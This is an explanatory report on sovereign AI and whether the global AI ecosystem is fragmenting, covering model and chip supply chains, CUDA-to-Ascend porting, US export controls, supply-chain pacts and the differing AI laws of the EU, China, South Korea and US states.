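# Sovereign AI and the Fragmentation of the Global AI Ecosystem

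## What would a split in global AI look like?

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, whether by building it, adapting it or securing access to it. In practice, this means national data centers, models trained at home and separate national rules. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), from a Swiss foundation that works on technology and international security, counts sovereign AI among the defining trends of the mid-2020s. It also raises the concern that competing technology blocs are hardening, and notes that the UN Secretary-General has warned repeatedly of "fragmented AI spheres".

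The fragmentation that matters for safety and trade is a loss of the ability to use, move, test or govern AI across borders. A world with dozens of national models might be much less fragmented than a world with only two, if the dozens ran on the same chips and outsiders could test them all. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what an AI service consists of.

### One chatbot, layer by layer

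People in the field think of an AI service as a "stack" of layers, which *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes as all the hardware and software in a working system. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, repeats a popular list of five layers, while Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, counts eight, including education and cybersecurity. For most purposes, six layers are enough: energy and data centers, chips, software, data, models and applications.

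Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, a language model that came out in May 2026. One worked example in the model's documentation has a user in Singapore ask in Malay for a four-room flat near Tampines, in the east of the city, for under $500,000, and ask what the monthly loan payment would be.

The bottom layer of the stack is electricity and a building full of servers. The servers hold graphics processing units, chips that perform many calculations at once. AI Singapore timed its model on two chips from the American company Nvidia, and the model produced about 49 tokens (word fragments) a second on the H100 and about 70 on the newer H200. US firms design most of the advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). In the layer above the chips, open-source software loads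 the model, passes requests to it and returns its answers. The software's interface is "OpenAI-compatible", so a programmer who has written an application for OpenAI's models can switch it to AI Singapore's model with few changes.

AI Singapore built the model by taking Qwen3.6-27B, released by the Chinese company Alibaba, and training it further on regional data in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Part of this training was distillation, in which the model learned to imitate the outputs of a larger Qwen model. The application built on top is a housing assistant that can search listings and calculate a mortgage. AI Singapore also used a foreign model, from OpenAI, as the judge in its test of conversation skills.

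So a national model, with public money behind it, has American, Taiwanese or Korean, and Chinese parts. That is fairly typical of sovereign AI.

AI Singapore could do all this because Qwen is an open-weight model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, 27 billion of them in this case, and anyone may download Qwen's weights, alter them and run the resulting model on their own machines. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send requests over the internet. This difference matters for sovereignty because Alibaba can stop publishing new versions of Qwen but cannot switch off the copy in Singapore. A ministry that rents access to a closed model would have no copy to run if the developer cut off its access.

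Few organizations can build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. AI Singapore's finished model, by comparison, fits on a single chip. CSET estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries.

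### What governments say they want

Given these figures, almost no state can own every layer; Belli calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries". Most do not seem to be attempting it. In *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace conclude that governments mainly want "agency", the ability to make choices that serve their own interests in a market that the United States and China dominate. Their likely strategy is to secure access to foreign models and chips and to build something at home in case that access fails. Domestic projects tend to be cheaper models for languages that the big developers serve badly.

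The memo draws on the two institutions' research and on a June 2026 workshop with outside experts. It offers an informed reading of what governments want, not a survey of them. According to the memo, governments fear dependence on a few suppliers, foreign companies extracting value from local data, and political subordination. Cyberattacks, engineered diseases and rogue AI agents have hardly figured in the debate. When the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, people abroad talked less about what the model could do than about Washington's "kill switch". The memo also finds a wide gap between announcements and the money and expertise to carry them out. It treats as unsettled which uses need frontier AI and which can make do with "good enough" AI.

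Singapore's description of its program fits this account. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page by IMDA, the government agency in charge, lists three aims for the S$70 million program: training people, building an AI industry, and creating a trusted environment for AI that includes a base model suited to the region's languages. The list does not include cutting out foreign suppliers, and the agency advertises that SEA-LION, the housing model's family, builds on foreign foundation models.

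The United States and China also want to supply AI to other countries. CSET describes an American plan to export the full stack, from chips to applications, and a Chinese firm, Zhipu AI, that sells foreign governments "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which consists of Chinese models running on hardware inside the customer's borders. The buyer controls where its data is stored but still depends on China for the technology. As Zhipu's offer shows, sellers have adopted the term "sovereign" too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites research that found Nvidia to be one of the earliest and main drivers of discussion about sovereign AI, and a chipmaker gains when every country wants its own data center.

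Singh and Sengupta put the choice between autonomy and openness into a formal model. A planner picks a level of openness O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation). The benefit, g ln(1 + kO), grows ever more slowly, while the cost of exposure to foreign suppliers, pO, grows at a steady rate. If α is the weight the planner puts on sovereignty and λ the sensitivity to risk, the best level is the one at which a little more openness brings as much as it costs:

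(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp

Isolation is the best choice only if the first step toward openness brings at least as much loss as gain, that is, if (1 − α)gk is no larger than λp. The result supports partial dependence, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. A loss that grows steadily poorly represents a supplier cutting a country off overnight, which governments say they fear.

### The splinternet

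The idea of a digital split is older than any of these models. OpenCanada, a foreign affairs magazine, traces the word "splinternet" to a 2001 Forbes article by Clyde Wayne Crews, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Crews favored a split, writing that "One Internet is probably not enough." He argued that because nobody owned the internet, every dispute over privacy, spam or pornography led to demands for regulation. He wanted companies to run their own networks, each with its own rules, and let users choose among them by contract. Banks and hospitals, for example, might keep confidential records on a network that wasn't connected to the public one.

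Later writers adopted Crews's word but opposed the splintering he had favored. In *The Splinternet* (2020), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the internet was breaking up into walled gardens, some corporate but more and more of them national, and that "we should stop it if we can". By then governments had a motive that Crews had not considered, because Edward Snowden had disclosed mass surveillance in 2013 and many of them had begun to look for ways to keep data and traffic within their borders.

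*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), a paper for the World Economic Forum, sorts 28 examples of fragmentation into three kinds. Technical fragmentation is a condition in the infrastructure that keeps systems from exchanging data fully and consistently, such as the incompatibility between the old and new versions of internet addresses. Governmental fragmentation consists of policies that constrain or prevent certain uses of the internet, such as blocking a website or requiring data to stay in the country. Commercial fragmentation consists of business practices that have the same effect, such as a video service showing a film in one country but not in another.

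Drake and colleagues made two further choices that apply well to AI. They did not count different languages and cultures as fragmentation, calling them "simply sources of difference". They also accepted that some fragmentation is good. For example, a company benefits from a firewall that cuts it off from part of the internet.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks that most of what people call internet fragmentation is misnamed. In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, he observes that the internet has been divided from the start, since it is a federation of self-governing networks that each decide whom to connect with and what to let in. Yet all of them use the same Internet Protocol, and he expects nothing to displace it because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Hill's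 review of Mueller's book on the subject, explains that, as a result, part of the network is worth less than the whole and few people will move to an alternative that hardly anyone uses.

Mueller argues that states are pursuing "alignment", by which he means forcing global communication into the borders of territorial jurisdictions. (This is unrelated to aligning AI with human aims.) They filter content, require local storage and favor local suppliers, and he says Germany, Brazil and the United States do this as well as authoritarian states. He thinks alignment destroys much of the value of a global space for trade and speech, but he sees the problem as political rather than technical, because the network stays compatible. His dispute with Drake and colleagues is partly about terminology, since they would class a blocked website as governmental fragmentation and he would call it alignment.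 The more substantial part is his prediction that attempts at a technical break will fail. Mailyn Fidler makes a newer argument, summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that fragmentation has become a way for states to project power outward, which complicates the picture of states turning inward.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Commentators have applied the idea of a fragmented internet to AI. A January 2026 commentary in China Daily warned that AI could end up under incompatible technical, legal and ethical frameworks, as it said the internet had. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, sees "techno-blocs" forming, which are coalitions of states and firms that share control over chips, computing power and models while shutting others out. In his account, a state may belong to several blocs at once.

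The comparison is misleading in one important way, because AI models don't need a common protocol to work, whereas a computer must use the Internet Protocol to be on the internet. A Qwen model and a GPT model can both help with the flat in Tampines without exchanging data, and neither gets worse if the other disappears.

Separate models are therefore much less alarming than separate internets would be. But Mueller's main reason for calm is also weaker for models, because a country that leaves the internet loses contact with everyone on the other side, whereas a country that replaces a foreign model with its own loses only the difference in quality, which it may accept. Network effects do exist elsewhere in the AI stack. Programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, largely because it has become the industry standard. Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) treats AI as one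 globally integrated system of devices, networks, data and software, and on that view the shared parts still keep much of the system connected.

The old comparison also becomes somewhat more apt again as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An AI agent, a program that takes actions on a user's behalf, needs common protocols to reach databases, shops and other software. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* warns that the interfaces agents use are becoming choke points, and notes that open versions are starting to come under bodies that no single vendor controls.

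AI fragmentation is also hard to measure because AI was never unified. Drake and colleagues could measure the internet's fragmentation against a baseline in which any device can reach any other device that accepts the connection. Without such a baseline, nobody can measure how fragmented AI is as a whole, only whether people can do particular things they want to do across borders.

### Four tests

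People discussing fragmentation often conflate four conditions. Separate ownership means that different states or companies own the parts, as when France's Mistral AI builds data centers in Europe with Nvidia as a partner. Different behavior means that models give different answers. Incompatibility means that a part made for one system does not work in another, or that approval under one law is not recognized under another. Lost access means that people can no longer use or examine a model, even if it is compatible with their systems. Separate ownership and different behavior count as fragmentation only where someone can show that they led to incompatibility or lost access.

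**Can parts be swapped?** *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "technical interoperability" to mean the ability to connect different systems. A related ability is replacing one part with another, as Singapore did in November 2025, when AI Singapore built the new version of SEA-LION on a Chinese foundation model instead of an American one (TechNode, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* counts variants on four foundation models, including Google's Gemma. A small country could therefore change model suppliers and continue its work. Chips are harder to replace because Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centers, by Weymouth's figure, and US export controls limit who may buy advanced ones.

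**Can one product lawfully serve several countries?** Faveri and colleagues use the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap between countries' rules, such as when several countries write the same standard into their laws. Where rules differ, a company can often meet the strictest ones and sell the same product everywhere, at some expense. This does not work when two laws demand opposite things, and a small company may give up on a market even where the laws do not conflict.

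**Do models answer alike?** Researchers can test this by putting the same question, in the same language, to models from different countries. Some divergence is the purpose of projects like SEA-LION, and by the reasoning of Drake and colleagues, a model that knows Malay idiom does not cause fragmentation. Divergence would look more like fragmentation if people who rely on different models stopped sharing basic facts, or if a finding about one model's safety told testers little about another's.

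**Can testers and rules reach every developer?** The housing assistant shows why this can be hard even when nobody hides anything. In January 2026 IMDA described the SEA-LION models as safety-tuned. The documentation for the May model warns that AI Singapore has not aligned it for safety or tested it against hostile prompts, and tells developers to do their own safety training. Both statements may be accurate, since SEA-LION includes many models. But a tester checking whether the assistant is safe has at least three parties to ask: Alibaba, AI Singapore and whichever company put it online.

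## How separate are the chips and software behind AI?

AI Singapore replaced an American base model with a Chinese one but kept using Nvidia chips. Replacing the chips would have been harder, mostly because of the software that connects a model to the chip it runs on. Few AI developers write this software themselves, but it largely determines how easily a country can switch chip suppliers.

### How model code reaches a chip

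Developers usually write a model in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks. PyTorch, which began at Meta, is the most common. In PyTorch a developer can multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with a single line of code, and a language model consists largely of such multiplications. The line specifies what to calculate but leaves open how the chip should do it. The rest happens in four steps:

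1. The framework turns the code into a series of operations and tracks which ones need the results of others.
2. A compiler merges operations where it can, so that the chip doesn't write a result to memory only to read it back a moment later. It then translates them into instructions for a particular type of chip.
3. Low-level routines called kernels do the heavy arithmetic. A kernel divides an operation among the chip's cores and decides which numbers to move into the small, fast memory beside each core. For common operations, the framework uses kernels that the chipmaker's engineers have already written and tuned.
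4. A driver queues the kernels and sends them to the hardware. If the model runs on several chips, a communication library carries results between them.

Kernels depend most closely on the details of the chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports how long memory reads took on Huawei's Ascend 950PR when the work was split into different numbers of blocks. They took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks and 391 with 64. The likely reason is that the chip has 56 cores of the relevant kind, so the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A programmer who knows this will split the work into 56 blocks. On a chip with a different number of cores, the same code might still give the right answer but take much longer.

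### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, launched in 2007 and includes a programming language based on C++, a compiler, libraries of tuned kernels and debugging tools. CANN is Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend chips. Most of CUDA is proprietary, while Huawei announced in 2025 that it would make CANN open source.

| Part | Nvidia | Huawei | What changes in a move |
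|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Same file | Same file | Nothing, unless the new chip lacks the number format |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's adapter | A few lines that name the device |
| Standard kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN libraries | Little, if Huawei has an equivalent |
| Custom kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C | Engineers must rewrite them |
| Links between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Engineers must retune them for the new network |

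A developer with an ordinary model may therefore have little to do. The work falls on frontier developers, who write their own kernels to get more out of each chip. They can't translate these kernels line by line because the chips work differently. Nvidia's chips run thousands of small threads and switch among them while some wait for data. Ascend chips have "cube" cores for matrices and "vector" cores for most other arithmetic, and developers have to plan how data moves between the two.

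DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has done much of this work in public. Shan and Patel report that it released Ascend support for six low-level software projects on September 30, 2026. They include its own DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, and DeepEP, which moves data between chips. Another is TileLang, an open-source language from outside DeepSeek that lets developers write more general kernels and leave more of the chip's details to a compiler. If TileLang works well on both kinds of chip, developers will have less to rewrite, though they will probably still tune the most important kernels by hand.

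Training a model is harder to move than running it (inference), partly because training needs more memory. A model the size of Singapore's, with 27 billion weights stored as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one H100. During training, the chips must also store the direction in which to adjust each weight and a record of earlier adjustments. In a common setup, this brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 432 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results, so training even a fairly small model takes many chips working together.

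These chips have to exchange results at every step, so one slow chip holds up the others and one broken chip can stop the run. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, a cluster of 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of at least one failure that day. Errors also build up during training, so a slightly inaccurate kernel may spoil a run only after days of work, whereas an engineer who moves a finished model can compare its answers with the original's right away.

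### US controls on chips

Chinese companies have a strong reason to take on this work, because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. The controls have expanded unevenly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider some exports of advanced chips to China case by case.

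The department then extended the controls to rented computing power on November 19, 2026. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without any chip entering China. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

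"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A leading developer uses many times that number for a main training run, so the rule also covers much smaller amounts of computing. Operators can't easily avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together.

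The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. The department cites the risk of diversion. At the same time, the department formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, so the US government was tightening controls on hardware while dropping a general control on models.

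### The November supply-chain pact

Four days before the rule took effect, the State Department announced that Singapore had joined the United States in a pact to protect AI supply chains. The pact, called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure.

Reports differ on whether nine or ten governments signed the declaration on AI supply chains. The better guide is the State Department's own list, which 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from a Chinese news site, gives as ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also has ten. Articles based on the Financial Times, such as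 EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), have nine. The difference seems to be Singapore, which is missing from the list in 박's Korean account, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026).

The signatories agreed to treat the security of these supply chains as a shared responsibility, and the State Department proposed five working groups. The declaration ranges from chipmaking equipment and know-how to ports and power systems. But, as 观察者网 notes, it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding restrictions on exports to China. China's foreign ministry responded by criticizing "closed and exclusive" circles in AI.

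Members of Pax Silica also disagree about how far to go. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 while lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block some sales to China by ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. He considers the initiative useful but reports criticism that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. For now, US law drives most of the hardware split, and the pact gives members a place to coordinate.

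### Chinese models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's experience shows that Huawei's Ascend chips have been harder to use for training than for inference. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

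Huawei had more success with its own model. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters (weights), on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30 percent of their theoretical computing power. Large-scale training on Ascend was therefore possible, at least for the company that designed the chips. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend.

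In June 2026 a team led by Huawei reported using 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train, or refine after the main training run, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all of the model's weights, which is a serious test of the software. But post-training usually takes much less computing power than the main run, and the announcement came from the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

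DeepSeek reportedly wants to move its main training run to Huawei chips next. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and the year as 2027. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on more domestic chips is a priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to Hess's *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (2026). These accounts are consistent, but they concern plans, and the 2025 attempt is a reason to wait for the result.

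Shan and Patel are more confident. They call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. But they also say manufacturing is a problem, because only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended standard. The company therefore sells the chip in many grades and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. Cost may also be a problem. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, uses local chips for some of its AI training, but EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that the chips' cost-effectiveness was "not yet ideal".

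### What still connects the two sides

Models move between China and the United States much more easily than chips do. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Amazon's cloud service offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and that Microsoft's has offered DeepSeek's R1. A business can use a Chinese model on an American company's servers. The newspaper has an interest in stressing cooperation, but customers can look these products up. The article also reports an October 2026 order to remove DeepSeek's products from the systems of US civilian agencies. Agencies lose access under the order even though the model would still run on their machines.

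Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also links American and Chinese AI. A developer that has a stronger model's weights can train its own model to match the probability the stronger one gives to every possible next word. A developer that can only buy access can train on the stronger model's answers, which carry less information but can be collected without the original developer's consent. Distillation reportedly happens in both directions. Tao cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, in training a system code-named Avocado. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

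PyTorch also connects the ecosystems, since developers on both sides can write in the same framework and let the layers below handle the differences. Protocols for AI agents may come to do something similar for applications. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. A small program called an MCP server gives an agent a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. For Singapore's housing assistant, one tool might search listings by district and maximum price. Whether the model is Qwen or GPT, it writes a request in the right format, and the same server runs the search and returns the results.

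Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets one agent pass a task to another. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, have adopted MCP, and a Chinese-led open-source project has developed the Agent Network Protocol, which is meant to let agents find and identify one another across the open internet. Programmers can write a bridge between two public protocols, so having several need not cause a split. Identity could be a bigger obstacle, since a shop may refuse an agent whose credentials it doesn't trust, even if its software can read the request.

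Some of this work happens in shared organizations. Tao reports that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, announced new projects in October 2026, including one from OpenAI for communication between applications and models and one from Alibaba for running agents in isolation.

### What national models are built on

Most countries outside the United States and China use parts from one or both. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed what companies sell as sovereign AI. They found 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported the construction of "AI factories", ready-made data centers for AI. The survey covered only flagship projects, so 25 is a minimum. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion for Nvidia, or 14 percent of its revenue.

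Meinhardt and colleagues also found that most sovereign products from the smaller companies they examined use foreign foundations. Some national and regional models do too. K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Latam-GPT, a regional project led from Chile, is built on Meta's Llama. Swiss universities trained Apertus from scratch, but they used Nvidia chips, which shows that a country can avoid a foreign base model and still depend on foreign chips. These examples don't establish what share of national models have an American or Chinese base.

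Depending on foreign models carries different risks from depending on foreign chips. Latam-GPT's developers would keep their copy of Llama whatever Meta did, and Singapore would likewise keep Qwen. But a country that can't get chips may have to wait. US export controls significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

### Can governments fence off hardware but not models?

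In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, the economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) thinks that policy can split the hardware supply chain but that models will keep moving between the two sides. Governments can count chips and stop shipments, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and she thinks distillation is very hard to police.

She is largely right about models, but the flow depends on decisions that companies and governments can change. Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models, and China has drafted export controls on AI technology. Anthropic's accusation also suggests that large-scale distillation can leave traces, although Anthropic found them only after millions of exchanges.

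US controls on chips separate American and Chinese hardware less than she suggests. The US needed the November rule because Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy, and it has also been willing to consider selling some advanced chips to China. Still, the controls have made it hard for DeepSeek to get enough computing power, and they are pushing DeepSeek and Huawei to work together. If the two companies succeed, the US will have less to withhold from China.

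Only some software carries over between the two ecosystems. They are incompatible mainly in their chips and the code closest to them. DeepSeek has published its Ascend kernels, for example, but they are of little use to someone with Nvidia chips. Above that level, the two ecosystems' frameworks, weights and agent protocols still have a great deal in common.

In *Global AI*, an article for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, Yadav describes a different division, between AI's suppliers and its users. He finds that research, computing power and investment are concentrating in a few places while use spreads. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 to $581.7 billion, and most of it went to economies that already dominated the field. The largest and fastest-growing groups of users are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

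The investment figure shows that supply is concentrated, because the larger total still goes mostly to the same economies. It doesn't show that concentration is increasing, which would require a rise in those economies' share. The rest of the argument is plausible, because using a model costs far less than building one, and competition has lowered the cost of use. Tao lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

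Concentrated supply is not in itself fragmentation, since systems that all rely on the same two or three suppliers might work together very well. But it makes any loss of access more damaging, and the users Yadav describes have little control over whether they lose access. In November, the United States added chip license requirements for five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, two of the fast-growing markets he describes.

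## Do national laws and standards prevent shared AI systems?

Export controls on chips affect who can build and run large models. Other laws, which differ by country, determine whether a company may offer a finished AI product to the public.

Suppose an American company wants to launch a chatbot that writes text and makes pictures. The company trained the underlying model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, earns more than $500 million a year and expects millions of users in each market. At that size, nearly every rule for advanced AI applies to it.

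### One chatbot in four markets

The European Union's AI Act treats a model separately from the chatbot built on it. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires a company that provides a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk.

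The company's model is well over that line, so the company must notify the Commission. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It needs a representative in the EU before launch (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on GPAI providers*). No official has to approve the model first. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

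The chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and its output must carry machine-detectable marks. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* summarizes a voluntary code that calls for two kinds of mark on a picture, such as signed metadata plus an invisible watermark. One is enough for ordinary text, and passages under about 150 words need no watermark. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the act's heavier duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, have been delayed by more than a year, to December 2027 at the earliest.

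Before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion in China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which helps foreign companies enter the market, the filing requirement applies to companies that train, fine-tune or host their own model. A company that only calls another company's filed model registers its application instead. Either way, the product must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By June 30, 2026, 988 services had completed filing, so the process has not kept Chinese companies from launching many products.

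The chatbot's answers must also follow content rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. AI-generated content needs visible and hidden labels. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes regulators pursuing services that omitted these labels. If the chatbot acts as a companion, rules in force since July 2026 require a further safety assessment before launch. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the company must repeat this assessment on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

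South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A company must tell users in advance that its service uses AI and label what the service generates. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US Commerce Department's trade service, says a notice in the interface may be enough inside the app, but downloadable pictures need clearer labels. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the company may also have to assess and manage its risks, depending on how advanced the model is and how widely it could affect people's rights. The company may then have to report the results to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

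A large foreign company also needs a representative in South Korea. By August 2026, only Anthropic had finished appointing and reporting one, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not completed the process. The small fine may help explain the delay. It is 20 million won (about $13,000) whether the violation is the first or the third, according to a Korean lawyer, 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*. The ministry is also generally holding off on investigations and fines during 2026.

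The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two start in 2027. In New York, covered companies must register by January 1 and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as serious injury or death for more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens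 AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Repeated work and real conflicts

The company can meet some of these duties by doing the work once and using it everywhere. Others require it to repeat similar work for each government, and in some cases one law requires what another forbids.

| Duty | EU | China | South Korea | US states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users it is AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | One notice, translated |
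| Register | Notify Commission | File before launch | No general register | New York | Repeated |
| Local presence | Representative | Local company, in practice | Representative | No | Repeated |
| Assess severe risks | Yes | Mainly content risks | Yes | Yes | Repeated, with shared evidence |
| Describe training data | Public summary | In the filing | Limited | California | Repeated |
| Report incidents | Yes | Under cybersecurity rules | Monitor and respond | Yes | Repeated |
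| Mark AI output | Machine-readable | Visible and hidden | Visible or machine-readable | California, for media | Repeated |
| Avoid banned political content | No such list | Yes | No such list | No | Separate version |

Repeated work is the largest group, with six of the eight duties. Dividing the duties differently would change the count, but probably not the order of the groups.

Companies may have to report the same AI incident separately in different jurisdictions. New York allows 72 hours, California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU's code of practice allows between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm. A company can meet every deadline by working to the shortest, but it still has to check several definitions of an incident and send several reports. Companies can also face repeated requirements within one country. South Korea's consumer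 regulator wants large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to name a representative by January 21 under a separate law, according to Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*.

Repeated work is also growing. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026) reports that Australia is planning its own law on risk assessment and incident reports.

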